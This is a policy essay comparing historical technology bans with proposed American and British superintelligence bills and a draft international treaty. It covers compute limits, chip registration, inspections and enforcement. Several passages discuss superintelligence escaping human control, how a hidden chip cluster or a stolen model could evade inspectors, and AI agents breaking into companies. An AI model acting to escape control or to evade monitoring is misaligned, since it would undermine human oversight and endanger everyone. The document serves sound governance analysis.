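A ban on construction is much easier to enforce than a ban on a capability, because inspectors can see a building site and measure its power supply. The bill would let the energy secretary inspect sites and demand documents, though it sets no fines or prison terms. Its main weakness is that companies could still train new models in existing data centres and find more efficient methods, so the moratorium might slow progress towards superintelligence without preventing it.

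They could also build abroad, so the bill bans exports of computer hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those it demands at home. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, share AI's profits with the public and prevent AI from displacing workers. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate, give local communities a veto and guarantee union jobs. Even the United States has no such laws, so at first the bill would stop nearly all exports of American AI chips, including to allies.

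The same list sets the conditions for ending the moratorium. The list could attract unions and environmentalists who care little about superintelligence, but a dispute about wages could then keep the ban in place after the safety problems had been solved. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

### What happens to the bills

All three American bills are still in committee. They lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any reintroduced version must start again. In early September, Forkast reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no cosponsors and called it a "legislative marker" rather than a near-term threat to companies. The sponsors could narrow the definitions if they reintroduce the bills. Casar's shorter bill probably has the best prospects of the three, since a ban that Trump opposes would need Republican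 votes to overcome a veto.

Sobel's bill is even less likely to pass. Stan explains that Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

The second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. It probably did not take place, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule are often not reached in the time available, and a single MP can then block one by calling out an objection. Sobel can ask for another date, but his bill will lapse when the parliamentary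 session ends.

The debate on 19 November could not change the law. Lake, a Welsh MP, used it to call for binding rules for the most powerful systems and limits on what he calls runaway machine intelligence. The government has not ruled out every new law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in September that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. But Mondaq reports that it has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down AI models in an emergency. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

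## A proposed treaty against superintelligence

The American and British bills would leave developers in other countries free to continue their work. A national ban usually protects the country that adopts it, even if other countries do nothing. Britain's ban on white phosphorus matches, for example, protected British match workers. But a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten every country, including those that had banned it, so a ban by one country alone would only delay the danger.

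A pause by the United States alone, or by the United States and China, might not gain much time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only how soon rivals would reach the American level of 2025, and nobody knows how far that level was from superintelligence.

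Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The group's draft treaty of November 2025 is the most detailed so far.

### The duty in Article I

Under Article I, member states could not develop or deploy superintelligence, or allow anyone in their territory to do so. They would also have to forbid work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. If countries outside the treaty pursued it, member states would have to help with reasonable efforts to stop them, or at least not obstruct those efforts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less demanding for states that have nuclear weapons. They promise not to help other states get them. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons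 without joining that treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, and the definition in the British bill has the same problem. The draft avoids it by presuming that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips and operations, but would not have to guess at intentions as they would with anthrax.

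The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could admit other members. The council would decide by consensus, and any member could veto proposals from the technical body in charge of inspections.

### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it, so they limit the number of operations used to train it.

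| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The treaty's ban would start at a tenth of the compute threshold in the Sanders bill. DeepSeek-V3, which the bill's pause would not cover, used about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. The limit is deliberately lower than what the leading models of 2025 needed, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute.

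The treaty would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit, and anyone could download many of them, so a ban on using them would have been hopeless. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine.

A developer in the middle band would have to show inspectors its code and training data, and use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away. Still, Chinese and American officials would be examining the work of each other's companies, and Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might leak.

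### Registering the chips

Inspectors cannot measure a training run they do not know about, so the draft also controls chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend.

Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them to declared sites if necessary, and register their location, type and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

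The limits on chips and on training work together. Suppose someone uses the largest unregistered cluster for a banned training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster would reach the limit after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume that the developer would use less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, and would run the chips at 50 per cent of their top speed instead of 40. Two years is the better figure for a treaty, which has to work against people who are trying to beat it.

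The table extends their calculation to larger clusters, assuming speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. The last column shows how easily they think governments could find a site of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | No registration required |
| 100 | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
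| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

The main gap is therefore a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips, which would cost perhaps $10 million at 2025 prices and could train an illegal model within weeks. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, so a small illegal run might do no harm. A run a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years.

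### What inspectors could check

New chips would be the easiest to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate its membership, so the draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without joining, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors at a declared site would have to find out what the chips were doing. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think that chips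 able to report securely on their own use are two to five years away.

Governments would search for secret sites with satellites, spies and informers, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum. They could also ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the whole Executive Council must agree to each one, so the United States or China could veto a search of its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar veto in the Security Council while it was breaking the ban on biological weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make their own checks. A veto would make those agencies suspicious, but they still might not know what was at the site.

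### Research and stolen models

Chip inspections cannot detect better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the same ability would take 1/27 of the computing, and 16 chips could match one of today's 10²⁴-operation runs in about four weeks instead of two years. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, did by a factor of about seven.

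The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or industrial robots, would remain unrestricted.

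Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are essential. Officials could interview these people, keep track of where they work and put auditors in some laboratories. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but the group concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. The ban on publishing would also invite a free-speech challenge in the United States. The group notes that American courts have never settled whether the government can automatically classify nuclear weapon designs that private citizens work out for themselves.

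Theft is another weakness, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, lists this among the ways AI differs from other technologies. A thief would need far fewer chips to run and adapt a model than its developer needed to train it. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 unregistered chips would take about ten weeks to reach the draft's limit on retraining an older model. The draft guards against theft mainly by preventing more powerful models from existing, so it would work much better if governments adopted it before companies trained such models.

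### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. In August 2025, they did not think AI models were clearly good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer. Inspectors could therefore focus on training and pay less attention to how people used existing models.

That assumption now looks doubtful, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. If existing models can speed up research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive and might become impossible as models improve.

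They also admit that many of their numbers are guesses and that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. They suggest that states start by exchanging information and add the harder obligations in stages.

### Countries outside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Access to chips would give governments a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

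A country might join the treaty to build up a chip industry and then leave. To prevent this, the treaty would require the Executive Council to approve every sale of chip-making machines between members, and would let it cap the number of AI chips made each year. A country that withdrew would be treated as a non-member, so it would be unable to buy new chips and could face sanctions if it tried to build superintelligence. Finland and its neighbours faced no such penalties when they left the mine ban.

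These measures would do little to restrain the United States or China, since each could train models on the chips it already had. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. Governments could gain more time to respond by destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they are not convinced that the extra time would be worth the loss of useful AI.

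### Cheating and the risk of war

One objection is that rivals will cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that cheating would be hard to hide, because a large AI project needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and some of the people working on it might be frightened enough to report it. They also say that a state would gain nothing by cheating, because everyone loses if anyone builds superintelligence.

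That last argument works only on leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, and so have no reason to build it secretly. A leader who thinks that his own scientists could control it has a strong reason to do so, especially if his rivals have stopped. The treaty would therefore need governments to take the danger seriously, in addition to good inspections.

Enforcement could also start a war. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country working towards superintelligence. If those failed, Article XII would let members take "drastic actions", on the grounds that self-defence may require a state to act first. The article cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

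Sanctions might well stop a small country, because it would have to import its chips. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre, however, could lead to nuclear war. The draft tries to slow escalation by giving an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also argue that a race could lead to war too, since AI that undermined nuclear deterrence could tempt a government to strike first. They may be right, but under the treaty a mistaken accusation of cheating could lead to an attack.

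### State power

Some critics fear the kind of government needed to enforce a lasting ban. AI Impacts quotes two of them from a 2023 debate. Nora Belrose thought a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would eventually fail without "a worldwide police state". Both worried that research would move to countries with weaker rules, and that better methods would one day let people build dangerous AI on a personal computer.

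*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It says a ban today could focus on large collections of specialised chips, but concedes that the banned work might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if research on chips and algorithms continues.

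The draft restricts this research partly so that governments won't have to monitor home computers. In effect, they would watch several thousand researchers to avoid having to watch everyone later. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they consider the alternative worse because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could hold power that nobody could take from them.

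AI Impacts answers the critics with historical examples. For about 35 years after 1978, nobody in the United States started building a nuclear power plant that went on to produce electricity, because regulators had made new plants too expensive. The rest of the economy kept growing, and the country did not become a police state. Opposition from scientists and activists also stopped most research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. AI Impacts argues that restrictions on an industry can slow it worldwide because most innovation happens in a few places and does not easily move. If investors and researchers left AI, training methods would also improve more slowly, and dangerous AI on a laptop would take longer to arrive.

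This is good evidence that a state can stop an industry without general repression, but nuclear power is an easier case than AI. Power companies could burn coal and gas instead, and a reactor built in France did not endanger Americans. A ban on new American reactors could work even if other countries kept building them, whereas Scher and colleagues want a ban that nobody ever breaks. AI Impacts also notes that most of its examples of global pauses have lasted only about fifty years. It doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary rules, since both would depend on each new generation believing in them.

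### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not a ban. Officials held a first round of talks in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

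Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described modest aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. These measures resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues suggest, but neither would limit what a company can train.

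Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

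Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That goal is compatible with a treaty, but also with a race between companies that promise to keep control. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would certainly include a treaty that put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

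Chips are an even harder subject. Three days before the leaders met, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but under the draft treaty, chip sales between members would normally be approved. AsiaOne reports that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to develop their own. Bessent thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors could no longer track most of the world's AI chips through a few companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

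The two governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

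## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eight conditions recur in the history of these bans: decision-makers accept that the activity does, or would do, serious harm; officials can tell what is banned from what is allowed; a substitute exists; there are few producers; the people who lose from the ban are few, divided or compensated; inspectors can detect breaches; rival countries cooperate; and the body that imposes the ban has clear legal authority.

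The table shows grades for each ban at the time of its adoption and for the AI proposals as of December 2026. A dash means the ban could achieve most of its purpose without the cooperation of rivals. The table includes American alcohol prohibition because it is the usual example of a ban that failed.

| Ban | Evidence | Clear object | Substitute | Few makers | Losers | Detection | Rivals | Authority | Has it held? |
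|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade, 1807 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| White phosphorus matches, 1908–12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Yes |
| Alcohol, United States, 1920 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
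| Asbestos, United States, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | — | No | No |
| CFCs, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Cloned children, 1998–2004 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | — | Yes | Yes |
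| Edited children, from 1997 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | — | Partly | Partly |
| Asbestos, United States, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | — | Partly | Too early |
| AI practices, European Union, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | — | Yes | Too early |
| American and British superintelligence bills | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Not passed |
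| Draft superintelligence treaty | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Not adopted |

Several of these grades are debatable. The CFC row describes 1990, when the treaty became a ban and scientists had already measured ozone loss over populated countries. The grade for evidence in 1987 would be "partly", because the delegates relied on forecasts. The slave trade is graded as having divided losers because some planters wanted to cut off their competitors' supply. American matches get a "yes" for authority only because Congress used a tax. The cloning laws have held, but they have hardly been tested, because nobody has shown that cloning a person is possible.

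The AI rows are harder to grade. Nobody seriously disputes that AI agents broke into companies in 2026, but experts disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence, so the evidence is partial. The draft treaty has a clearer object than the bills because inspectors can count computing operations, although the same number of operations will produce a more capable system each year. "Few makers" is true of the companies that train the leading models, but not of the people who could run or adapt a model once someone releases or steals it.

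### Passing a ban and keeping it

Five of the bans have clearly held: those on the British slave trade, white phosphorus matches, CFCs, blinding lasers and cloning children. In all five, decision-makers accepted the evidence of harm, those who stood to lose were few, divided or compensated, and the legal authority was clear. These bans also met every other condition at least in part, except that Britain gave up its slave trade without its rivals' agreement. It then spent decades securing that agreement with treaties, money and warships.

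When a ban met a condition only in part, something else usually compensated. CFC producers had no finished substitute, so the treaty gave them a phase-out schedule and exemptions. The laser protocol defines the banned weapon loosely and has no inspectors, but armies had little use for the weapon. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, likewise attributes the success of the cloning bans to very low demand. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when many people want a technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. Even among the successes, he writes, "None of the bans have been watertight".

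Some conditions matter mostly before a ban is adopted, and others mostly afterward. Canada got the mine ban adopted by leaving out the states that would have blocked it, and members are now withdrawing because one of those states, Russia, kept its mines. Governments readily banned biological weapons because generals expected them to be of little use, but for the same reason nobody wanted to pay for inspections. Both cases fit Nadelmann's point that wide support for a ban is not enough if the banned activity is hard to police.

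States must also decide when, if ever, a ban ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. None set conditions for ending the whole agreement, and most of their exit clauses cover withdrawal by a single state. Proposals for an AI moratorium differ in setting such conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, would lift a halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. A stated end probably makes a ban easier to pass, since supporters do not have to oppose the technology forever, but it also lets opponents claim from the first day that developers have met the condition.

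### Did earlier regulation help?

Governments regulated the slave trade, matches, asbestos, CFCs and landmines before they banned them. The regulations did most to help bring about a ban when they produced figures that campaigners or governments could use. Dolben's Act limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry, and abolitionists used the legal limit for the *Brookes* in their picture of that ship. The British factory inspectorate commissioned a survey that found how many asbestos workers were ill. Under the ozone treaty, panels of engineers reported how quickly each use of CFCs could end, and member countries could then tighten the schedule without negotiating a new treaty.

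Rules also gave opponents of a ban one of their best arguments. Slave traders cited the limits on crowding, match makers cited years without a case of phossy jaw, and Canada told the World Trade Organization that careful handling made an asbestos ban unnecessary. In the sixty-eight years between Britain's asbestos dust rules and its ban on white asbestos, officials could see conditions improve in the factories the rules covered while deaths rose elsewhere.

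Nobody can know whether Parliament would have abolished the slave trade sooner without Dolben's Act. The House of Lords and the war with France contributed more to the delay after 1792, so the Act probably did little to postpone abolition. The argument that regulation delayed a ban is much stronger for asbestos. The difference seems to be whether the regulator measured the harm that remained and had the power to act on it.

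This favours AI rules that produce information, such as compulsory incident reports and outside tests. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models, so it could enforce a stricter law if the EU passed one. But governments learned about asbestos and phosphorus by regulating them while the harm continued, which would be a poor way to learn about an AI system that might do most of its damage at once.

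### Alcohol and the claim that prohibition fails

Prohibition had the firmest legal basis of any ban in the table. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in January 1919, outlawed making, transporting and selling intoxicating liquor from the following year, but not drinking it. Americans repealed the amendment in December 1933, less than fourteen years after the ban began, and it is still the only one they have repealed.

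*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, because bootleggers did not report their sales. Consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then rose over the next several years to between 60 and 70 per cent. It hardly changed immediately after repeal in 1933, and took about another decade to return to roughly its old level. If the law had still been holding consumption down, repeal should have caused a jump, so by then people may have been drinking less mainly because of changed habits or the poverty of the Depression.

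Miron's later estimates are less favourable to the ban. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Miron suggests that prices may not have risen much, because illegal suppliers could cheaply avoid taxes and regulations, or that the ban made alcohol more attractive. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) used state death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause. It found that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent and that earlier state bans had done very little. All these figures are indirect, but none supports the popular belief that Prohibition greatly increased drinking.

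*Alcohol as cultural asset* attributes the repeal of Prohibition to the Depression, when the government could raise money by taxing legal alcohol instead of incomes, and gives less weight to organised crime. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission which found that problem drinking and arrests for drunkenness fell in the early years, but that the public resented the loss of personal freedom. The two accounts are compatible, since the need for tax revenue added urgency to a repeal that was popular because people resented the ban. A ban on AI could face the same pressure in a recession if governments came to see the industry as a source of growth and revenue.

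Prohibition banned something that millions of people enjoyed and could make at home. Police could easily find illegal bars, but there were too many to close. A narrow ban on superintelligence would be different because nobody uses superintelligence yet. A ban broad enough to cover today's chatbots would take a familiar product away from a very large number of people, which would make it comparable to Prohibition.

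### Bans as postponements

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues more generally against bans in *The Futility of Prohibition*. He looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the last thousand years and found about 40. Most did not last much longer than a technology normally takes to become obsolete, and a technology banned in one place thrived in another. He concludes that bans "are in effect postponements". His chart also shows that later bans were shorter than earlier ones.

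The chart includes only bans that have ended, so the bans on slave trading and white phosphorus matches would not appear on it however long they have lasted. Recent bans would also look shorter than older ones even if bans had not become less durable. A ban that began ten years before Kelly drew the chart could appear only if it had lasted less than ten years, whereas one from 1600 had four centuries in which to end.

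Kelly's historical examples are uncertain too. He says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while the legal scholar Matthijs Maas says the ban lasted 250 years. Kelly's longest example is China's ban on ocean-going ships, but Sandberg considers the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans highly debatable.

Nobody wants white phosphorus matches any more, but the ban helped to make them obsolete, as the ozone treaty did with CFCs. Kelly therefore could not dismiss the surviving bans merely because they cover things that nobody wants. He also concedes that delay can be useful if a better technology arrives in the meantime. A moratorium on superintelligence is meant to create that kind of delay, so even if Kelly is right that bans only postpone technologies, he has not shown that this one would be futile.

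### Technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radioactive dust as a weapon, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. In England, investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

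These cases are good evidence against the idea that people build everything they can, but weaker evidence for bans. Maas acknowledges that some projects ended because they cost too much, seemed unlikely to work or fell to political infighting. Treaties, public opinion or concern about risk appear to have been decisive in only a few cases. He also lists features that made restraint easier, such as a long wait before any profit, control by a single institution and public dislike, and finds them weak or absent in AI. The long wait for profit is absent now, because companies earn money from each model while they develop a more capable one.

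In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts looks for cases where the technology was plainly valuable, drawing on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, and that challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Social norms, often backed by regulation, held these technologies back anyway. Regulators contributed because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong, but seldom for refusing something that would have gone well.

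Restricting use can also slow development. At first, the cost of building nuclear plants fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. If this also applied to AI, limits on selling advanced models would slow research. But a company can learn a lot by using a model internally, so a ban on sale alone might do little to slow research.

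AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its cases is that nobody knows who could have collected the benefits. A cooler climate, for example, would help everyone but would not make the company that paid for it rich. People may therefore have resisted a financial incentive of $10 billion rather than $1 trillion. AI developers can charge for their product, and investors have already spent far more than $10 billion on AI.

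### How much protest has mattered

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, estimated how much protest had contributed to past restraint. He counted open letters and public advocacy as protest. The table gives his ranges for how many percentage points protest added to the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
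| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The arms control treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
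| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

Harrison spent only a few hours on most of these cases and says he may have missed important factors. He also rewrote his definition after a reader pointed out that the original overstated the effect by treating each outcome as certain once people protested. The numbers are therefore informed guesses, and the ranges probably understate the uncertainty.

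The order of Harrison's estimates is more useful than their size. He estimates that protest had the most influence over a single university experiment or one region's policy, and much less over treaties. Campaigners against superintelligence will eventually need a treaty. His case of genetically modified crops is more encouraging for them, because European opinion turned against a profitable product without any disaster. But the crops still spread in other parts of the world.

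### The selection problem

Historians write more about successful bans than about failed campaigns, which can make a common condition look decisive. Suppose campaigners seek 100 bans and win ten. A substitute for the technology is available in all ten successes and in 60 of the 90 failures. Only ten of the 70 campaigns with a substitute succeed, or about 14 per cent, but someone who studied only the successes would find a substitute every time and might conclude that having one nearly guarantees a ban.

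The comparison of historical bans covers only bans that governments adopted, so it leaves out failed attempts such as the bills in Congress, which Sandberg mentions, to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder. It also has only five clear successes. If each condition were present in three quarters of all attempted bans and had no effect on the outcome, the chance of finding it in all five successes would be 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. With eight conditions, we would expect about two to appear in every success by chance, and the table shows three. Anyone grading the cases also knows how they ended, and can easily grade a doubtful entry to fit the outcome.

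The bias can also run the other way because, as Maas points out, people remember the weapons that governments failed to control and forget the ones nobody built. When they notice an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. A study of bans will probably make prohibition look too easy, and a study of existing technologies will make restraint look too rare. Better evidence for the conditions comes from seeing how each one worked within a case, such as the ruling that ended the 1989 asbestos ban or the patent licences that won over the match makers.

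### Advanced AI against the eight conditions

Most of the historical bans came after people had been harmed. The clearest exceptions are the bans on blinding lasers, on cloning children and, in most countries, on gene-editing children, and hardly anyone stood to lose much from those bans. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before the harm and also overcome opposition from a large industry, and none of the earlier bans did both.

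Scher and colleagues want to act early because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers the possibility that leaders will act only after AI has become very advanced and caused substantial harm. The evidence would be better by then, but a ban would be harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that to contain a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to restrict the hardware that could run it, which is substantially harder than restricting training. Waiting for the kind of proof that supported earlier bans could therefore make an AI ban unenforceable.

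A limit on computing power gives the law something specific to restrict, but officials would have to keep revising the limit as training methods improved. Match inspectors did not have this problem, because the toxicity of white phosphorus stayed the same.

Specialised AI may be a substitute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes allowing some uses of AI during a moratorium, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, and adding others as researchers come to understand AI better. This would preserve many of the benefits of AI, but it would offer little to a company whose investors expect superintelligence or a government that wants a military advantage.

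The small number of producers is the condition that most favours a ban. Most of the leading development takes place in the United States, and only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that stopping production of new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. This estimate looks optimistic. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and companies could build much more capable systems with the chips they already own.

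Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He argues that controls modelled on nuclear ones could suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built or acquired them. Chips, like nuclear material, are costly and hard to make. A trained model is more like encryption software, which the United States largely failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. A ban therefore has a better precedent while it can still rely on controlling chips.

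The companies that would lose from a ban on dangerous AI are influential, and the American and British bills offer them no compensation. They disagree about how to slow down, and some of their employees want a ban, but no leading company supports one. Legislators could weaken the companies' opposition by letting them keep selling their existing models, as the draft treaty does, or by paying for equipment that the ban made useless.

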